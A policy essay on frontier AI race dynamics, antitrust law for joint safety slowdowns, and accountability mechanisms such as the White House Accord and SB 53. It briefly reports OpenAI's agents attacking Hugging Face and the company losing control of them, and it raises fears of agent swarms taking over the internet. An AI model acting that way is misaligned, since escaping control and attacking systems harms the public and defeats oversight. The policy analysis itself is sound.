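Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

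The two models differ because they describe the effects of information in different situations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams simply race, and a team that learns its rival is close has a reason to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms may be able to hold each other to a slower pace, which is presumably harder when one of them could secretly be pulling ahead. Knowing a rival's capabilities therefore seems more useful when companies have a slower pace to enforce.

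### Knowing a rival's precautions

A company can know exactly how capable a rival's AI system is without knowing how carefully the rival tested it. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race varies what teams know about capabilities, while each team infers the others' precautions from their interests. Having evidence of those precautions, rather than inferring them, could let the teams escape the race.

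With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5 again, the leader's expected value without an agreement is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both promised full safety, the leader would still win, and these values would rise to 1 and 0.5. The leader would have no reason to break the promise, but the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Suppose the leader notices the cheating in time with probability q, and the two teams then go back to racing. Cheating is worth about 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q to the follower, so the follower gains by cheating only if q is below one half. In this example, an inspector who would probably catch the follower is enough to make full safety stable. If e = 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success, and only guaranteed detection would deter it from cheating.

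In this model, only the company just behind the leader has a reason to cheat, which suggests inspecting that company rather than the leader, whom people worry about most. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support, finding that players who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so evidence that a rival had been careful might encourage care in return. However, company boards may behave differently from people playing a game.

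Customers could also punish a developer if they found out it was careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer earns nothing if it is exposed. If skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, it gets two thirds of the market instead of half when competing with a safe rival. Ignoring the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, it would earn more on average from the market by being safe if the chance of exposure were above 25%.

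Rivals could exchange evidence of precautions without revealing much about capabilities, for example by proving that an outside team had finished its tests before a release. Some disclosures would still reveal capabilities, such as a company telling its rivals that it has just tightened security because a model crossed a threshold for hacking.

### Safety methods that also speed up capabilities

Sharing safety research could make a race more dangerous if the research also helps rivals build stronger models. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 tests that reasoning was useful for both a model's general capabilities and its safety. A company that taught a competitor how to train models to reason safely would probably also help it build a more capable one. This could be harmful because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains, safety researchers have less time to work with models at each level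 of capability when developers advance faster.

The objection is much weaker for the information that companies have mostly shared so far. A rival can use a list of jailbreaks or a test for blackmail to find what it needs to fix, but these would hardly help it train a stronger model.

In the race model, sharing a method that does have both effects would reduce the danger as long as it shortened precautions by a larger proportion than it shortened the leader's lead. Suppose a shared method halves the time that precautions take, so that a team's score is c − s/2. To overtake, the follower must now give up twice as much safety as before, and the leader's safety becomes min(1, 2D/e). With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If the same method also helped the follower to halve the lead, the leader's safety would fall back to 0.4.

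But a shared method could also backfire even if it doesn't make anyone's models more capable. Suppose it takes no time to use and cuts the remaining danger by a tenth at every level of precaution. Overtaking then becomes less risky for the follower, so the leader has to cut its own precautions further to stay ahead. In the example, the leader's chance of success falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Real companies may not respond so precisely to small changes in risk, but the calculation is a reason to prefer sharing methods that make careful work quicker, such as automated tests, over methods that make careless work less dangerous.

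Giving the loser a stake in the winner's success lowers e, which also reduces the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the known-capabilities version of the model to analyse a promise by companies to share very large profits. A follower that expects a good share has less reason to try to overtake the leader.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This is the most ambitious promise of collaboration that any frontier developer has made. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

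In the race model, such a promise would be very valuable, because a leader that was sure the follower wouldn't overtake it could take full precautions, however small its lead. But the leader would have to believe the promise, and several features of the wording make that difficult.

The Charter doesn't specify who estimates the probability that a rival will build AGI within two years. If the rival put its own chance at 60% and OpenAI put it at 45%, OpenAI could go on competing in good faith. OpenAI would also have to make its estimate without seeing the rival's unreleased models, which may be the best evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, so this evidence would probably be hardest to get when OpenAI most needed it.

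**The other project's values.** The same paper notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. OpenAI would have to decide that a direct competitor was careful enough to deserve its help, even though deciding otherwise would be worth a great deal of money to OpenAI.

OpenAI's promise is easiest to apply when another project is far ahead of it. In 2026 the leading companies' models were only a few points apart on Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI thought that it and a rival each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, it might argue that the rival wasn't going to build it first.

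The OpenAI Charter doesn't specify whether assisting another project means lending staff, handing over chips or giving up OpenAI's own models. The company's investors and customers would have strong views about each.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions in advance. It could name an independent panel with access to both companies' unreleased models, and promise to stop training more capable models if the panel found that the rival was ahead, met published safety criteria and had a better-than-even chance of success. The panel would only need to tell OpenAI its conclusion, so the rival wouldn't have to reveal its methods or test results to OpenAI. The promise would be easier to trust if other developers made it too. Even then, the companies would need legal advice before signing, because competition law is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to stop competing.

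## Competition law and agreements to slow development

If the leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, they might make everyone safer, but they would also be acting like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for better products, and no company would lose sales to a faster rival. American competition (antitrust) law protects those customers, and courts have rarely accepted safety as a justification for harming them.

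### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed proposals to slow AI development, describes two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

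Courts treat some agreements as illegal "per se", which means they don't ask what effect the agreement had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output. Such agreements are illegal even when they serve a good cause. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have meant better legal help for the defendants.

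Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, though they don't count every kind of benefit. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, ruling that an agreement can't be justified on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. The case is a serious obstacle for AI companies, whose main argument for a joint slowdown is that racing each other is dangerous.

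Companies can still argue that an agreement makes a market work better. In 1999 the US Supreme Court said a dental association's limits on advertising needed a fuller analysis, partly because patients can't easily check what dentists claim. AI developers could similarly argue that customers can't judge a model's safety and would benefit from a common standard.

A restriction may also be lawful if it is ancillary, meaning part of a wider legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. For example, a baker who sells her shop can promise not to open another one next door, because buyers would pay much less without that promise. Similarly, two AI companies might agree to test each other's unreleased models and promise not to train on what they see. The promise limits competition a little, but neither company would hand over a model without it. A promise to delay both releases until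 Christmas would be much harder to defend as ancillary, because the companies could run the tests without it.

### From threat warnings to training limits

No court has yet decided how these rules apply to safety agreements between AI developers, so the third column below is a prediction.

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Likely treatment in the US | What would increase the legal risk |
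|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical threat data, such as jailbreaks | All its products, prices and plans | Lawful | Adding release dates or research plans to the warnings |
| A common test standard | Whether to release a model, whatever its score | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Designing tests that smaller rivals can't pass |
| A joint release threshold, so that nobody releases a model with a given dangerous ability until it passes agreed tests | What to build, and how fast | Uncertain | Applying the threshold to models that pose no special danger |
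| A joint limit on training, such as a cap on computing power | What to do below the limit | At serious risk of outright condemnation | Having no wider collaboration that needs the limit |

An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, makes a similar distinction. It compares sharing threat indicators, incident reports and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity work, and describes a greater risk of breaking competition law when companies discuss capabilities, training investment and release timing.

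Even a group that exchanges warnings can raise competition concerns if it excludes others. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aicentral, cites an analysis suggesting that Anthropic's Project Glasswing might break the Sherman Act. Members of this consortium look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and share what they learn, but they also get exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. A member's rival could reasonably object to the exclusive access, even if it accepted the sharing.

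Companies have also used safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court later held that they could be liable, although the association claimed to be setting a safety code. An AI standards body could avoid being captured in this way by giving smaller developers and outside experts real voting power.

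A further problem is that the body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed would reportedly have no government supervision, unlike FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator it would copy. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission had power over them. Without a government agency in that role, the AI companies couldn't expect the same immunity.

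A release threshold is easier to defend than a training limit because it lets a company sell its model as soon as the model is safe, while a training limit applies however safe the model is. The wording of an agreement would matter too. Holland & Knight think a court would view companies much more favourably if they jointly paid for safety research but set their own timetables than if they promised to slow down together.

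### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He didn't want companies to stop training models, and proposed three steps:

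1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them, to verify safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and deal with the difficulty of verifying compliance.

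Each company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did, so it raises few antitrust problems. The second step requires an agreement between rivals. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that this agreement could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. An agreement on any of these could amount to a joint limit on training.

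Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He wanted the government to mediate talks between companies or at least enable them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement that came out of them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

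### The lawsuit over the alleged pact

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

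The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

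The suit looks weak on the public facts. The Sherman Act requires an agreement, and four executives can say similar things on the same day without having made one. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators, but his post didn't specify a delay or a limit on training. The July statement was mainly a request to governments, and the law generally protects such requests. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they had lost something, and their subscriptions are unlikely to have become noticeably worse in six days.

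However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety privately for weeks. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand records of those talks, and an email proposing a release date would be far more damaging than an essay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a coupon publisher whose chief executive had proposed terms to its only rival during a call with investors. In his essay, by contrast, Amodei openly asked the government for permission.

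The case seems to be at an early stage. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, still described it as new.

### Officials and OpenAI on the need for a waiver

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from new competitors.

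Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and said that anyone at a frontier company who had a concern "would get a meeting". Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them.

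Two officials from the previous administration saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already dealt with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, said companies didn't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

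OpenAI partly agreed with them. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI didn't have to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. But the talks reportedly didn't cover a general slowdown, so Lehane could be right about them even if Amodei's second step would need a waiver.

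### The argument for an exemption, with objections

The argument for letting companies slow down together depends on five premises.

1. *More time would make AI safer.* Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough to teach researchers what goes wrong. The objection is that developers outside the agreement, including those of open-weight models, would keep going and could catch up before the safety work was finished.
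2. *Companies won't slow down enough alone.* The plaintiffs and Kanter reply that each company is responsible for its own products. OpenAI did pause some training by itself after the Hugging Face attack. But it had just lost control of its agents, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept a much longer delay while its rivals continued.
3. *An agreement would work sooner than regulation.* An agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and Amodei himself called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. His supporters could answer that President Trump had dismissed warnings of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, which made strict federal rules seem unlikely.
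4. *Current law deters agreements that would help.* Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more collective safety work than the debate suggests. This is a good answer for threat warnings and probably for common tests. It is much less convincing for a training limit.
5. *Congress could write an exemption that companies wouldn't abuse.* PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry about strengthening the biggest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that Amodei's proposals would burden new companies with costs that only rich incumbents could afford.

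Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a small survey published in November, sided with the objectors in opposing an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another didn't want agencies to weigh safety against competition at all, thinking the engineers' case might forbid it and fearing that other social goals would soon become excuses for restricting competition.

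I think the objections defeat the case for a broad exemption, but not the case for every kind of legal protection. Kanter and Woodward are probably right about the cooperation they describe, but neither explains how rivals could lawfully agree to train smaller models. Under the engineers' case, a court may be unable to accept the most honest reason for such an agreement. Congress could set the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with each other on anything. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) now makes legislation the main proposal, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

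### Existing routes and what they leave out

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would not normally challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update.

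In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review. They describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. This suits a precise plan, such as a common test with published rules. In 2000 the department used the procedure to approve an electricity research institute's plan for sharing cybersecurity information. But the department can still change its mind after issuing a favourable letter, and the letter doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs. According to Mondaq's article, courts may still find such guidance persuasive.

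The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures stronger protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. If a court found that a venture had cost each of ten million subscribers $1 a month for a year, members that had given notice would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The act also covers organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in developing those standards.

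The act fits a shared laboratory for safety research quite well. It wouldn't protect an agreement to slow development, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, and a cap on each company's own training would be such a restriction.

The best precedent for sharing threat data is a joint statement from April 2014, in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could exchange the signature of a malicious program, for example, but had no similar assurance about prices, output or strategic plans. In 2015 Congress went further with a temporary law that exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. A similar measure for AI could cover information about jailbreaks and attempts to steal model weights, but neither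 precedent settles whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed something close to an AI version. According to Asianet Newsable's account of a Bloomberg report, their exemption would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would help a company warn its rivals about escaping agents, but it wouldn't let them agree on a release date.

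The proposal's future depends on the annual defence bill. Bloomberg reported in mid-September that the senators' text was part of that bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but "sought" in her headline suggests that its place in the bill was no longer certain. Congress hadn't finished the bill by late November, so the exemption wasn't yet law (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

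### How carmakers' technical meetings became a cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

The companies' engineers had been meeting to develop a system that sprays AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. A car that carries and uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could then be fairly confident that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it.

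The Commission had no objection to some of this cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tank, discussions of AdBlue's quality, and joint work on software that controls the dose. These made the technology easier to use without limiting how well any company's cars could clean their exhaust.

AI developers could make the same mistake with a common test standard. If they agree to give outside testers at least ten days with each model, any of them can still offer 20. If they also agree that nobody will offer more than ten, they have stopped competing on safety. Customers and the public would then get the minimum from everyone, even if one developer was willing to do more.

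The carmakers held back a technology that protects people, while AI companies that agreed to slow down would hold back one they consider dangerous, and most people would judge the two very differently. But the Commission punished the carmakers for restricting technical development, without accusing them of fixing prices, and a limit on training restricts technical development much more directly than a small AdBlue tank does.

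### How EU law would treat the four agreements

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. Enforcers don't need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough in cases involving pricing software.

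Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 includes a written exception. Companies can rely on it if they prove four things: the agreement improves products or promotes progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Applied to the four agreements, this would probably mean the following:

- **Threat data.** Companies could share it lawfully if they kept out commercially sensitive information, such as when they plan to release a model.
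- **A common test standard.** This would be low-risk if any developer could help write it, the procedure was transparent, everyone could use the result on fair terms, and companies remained free to do more or to ignore it.
- **A joint release threshold.** This would probably restrict competition, so the companies would need the exception. They would have a reasonable case if the threshold covered only serious dangers and an independent body decided who had passed.
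- **A joint limit on training.** The Commission could treat this as a restriction by its very object, as it did with the carmakers. The exception would still be available in theory, but the companies would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

The benefit to consumers may be easier to prove in the EU than in an American court. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a wider benefit to society, such as cleaner air, can count as a benefit to consumers if the people who benefit are largely the same as the people who buy the product. Nearly everyone, including AI subscribers, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but it would be hard to prove how much a particular limit on training reduced the danger.

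Even with an antitrust waiver from the US government, American developers that agreed to slow development could have to defend the agreement under EU competition law. That law applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe, wherever the companies sign them, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

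## Accountability: voluntary promises and legal duties

A company is accountable when it has a duty to answer to someone who can check its conduct and impose a consequence. It can be quite transparent without having any such duty. Competition authorities, for example, can investigate companies, decide whether they broke the law and fine them. Until recently, hardly anyone had that kind of power over AI companies' safety promises.

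METR could publish its finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the pace of the company's research, but it couldn't fine Anthropic or make it correct the report. Accountability can exist without much public transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services keeps developers' summaries of internal risks confidential, but the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that doesn't send them.

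Bad publicity is also a consequence, since customers and staff may leave. But it works best when people can easily understand what a company did wrong and have somewhere better to go, and neither is reliably true of frontier AI.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with governments, but nobody had the job of monitoring whether they kept these promises.

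*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It scores all 16 companies using only what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

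The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made images and audio | 92.2% | Companies that made no such models mostly got the points automatically |
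| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Companies did even worse on the single indicator for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and some had good reason to say little about how they protect their models' weights. On the other hand, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. They also couldn't tell which steps the companies would have taken anyway.

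OpenAI ranked first, but the score has limits. The indicators covered whether a company tested its models for certain dangers, but not whether it could contain the models during the tests. Still, the study shows that 17 months after the first companies signed, the public couldn't confirm almost half of what they had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise on its own in its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing the training of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version did commit Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

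The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, also told TIME that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without a fixed point at which the company must stop, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

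Anthropic's argument is reasonable and resembles Bostrom's point that a developer with a short lead can't delay for long without losing it. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic was transparent about dropping the promise, since it announced the change and anyone could compare the two versions, but it didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

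OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work after the Hugging Face attack, though neither had promised to. But the 2023 pledge was supposed to make Anthropic stop before a serious failure.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

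The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, which has four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them too. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

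This structure is sensible, and its second and third layers might have caught some of OpenAI's failures that summer. Applying the six questions for turning a principle into a duty shows what the structure lacks.

| Question | The Accord's answer |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Every company that trains and deploys frontier models, six of which signed |
| What must they do? | Maintain four layers of controls and audits, with key terms undefined |
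| To whom do they owe it? | Auditors and internal teams report to the company's own board |
| By when? | The four layers have no deadlines |
| Who checks? | An auditor that the company works with, using no agreed method |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies don't have to publish their audit results. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are undefined. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor, ask it a narrow question, file the answer and truthfully claim to have done what the Accord asks. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*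 that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

A former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, judged the pact's wording by that committee's standards. CFIUS may only accept agreements that are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official objects that the signatories merely "believe" each company "should" implement the controls, a statement that no evidence could show to be false. The only thing they clearly say they "will" do is meet regularly about standards.

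That is a little too harsh, because the text also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is closer to a promise. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the Accord should give people more confidence in the technology. If a company makes such statements but lacks the controls, a state might be able to sue it for misleading people. California's case against OpenAI will help show whether that is realistic.

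### What the laws require and what a breach costs

The main laws on frontier models now in force or about to start rely mostly on disclosure.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must publish or do | Outside audit | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that used more than 10^26 operations for a model and have revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk summaries at release | Not required | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
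| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same documents | Not required | Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties usually starting at 10^25 operations | Publish a summary of training data; assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | In the Code of Practice, with exceptions | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

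Illinois has a frontier safety law as well, SB 315, so a large developer may have to answer to three state governments.

SB 53 requires companies to comply with their own safety frameworks. A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework to run. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have punished Anthropic for secretly ignoring a pause pledge that was still in its framework, but it doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing one.

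Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in another way, so refusing to sign frees them from less than leaving the White House Accord would.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to this gap. In its original version, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have required developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 originally would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier,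 as the factories in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company saves by breaking the rule. If it saves S, and has a probability q of paying a fine F, the fine alone deters it only when

q × F > S.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $20 million by holding a model back for a week to finish a required report. Under SB 53, releasing the model on time and publishing the report late would save it $19 million, even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, so a 5% chance of paying it would cost $30 million on average, and waiting would be cheaper. A real company would also care about its reputation and what a court might order it to do, but California's fine is small enough that compliance would depend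 mostly on these other pressures.

### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The most developed proposal began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

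The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. This preemption of state law has been the most contentious part. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill.

The lawmakers later split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the act would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

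According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. New York could then keep or add a stricter rule, which the July version might have blocked. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

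Other proposals vary widely. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to be able to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would require audits of high-risk systems for political bias, which is very different from auditing them for catastrophic risk.

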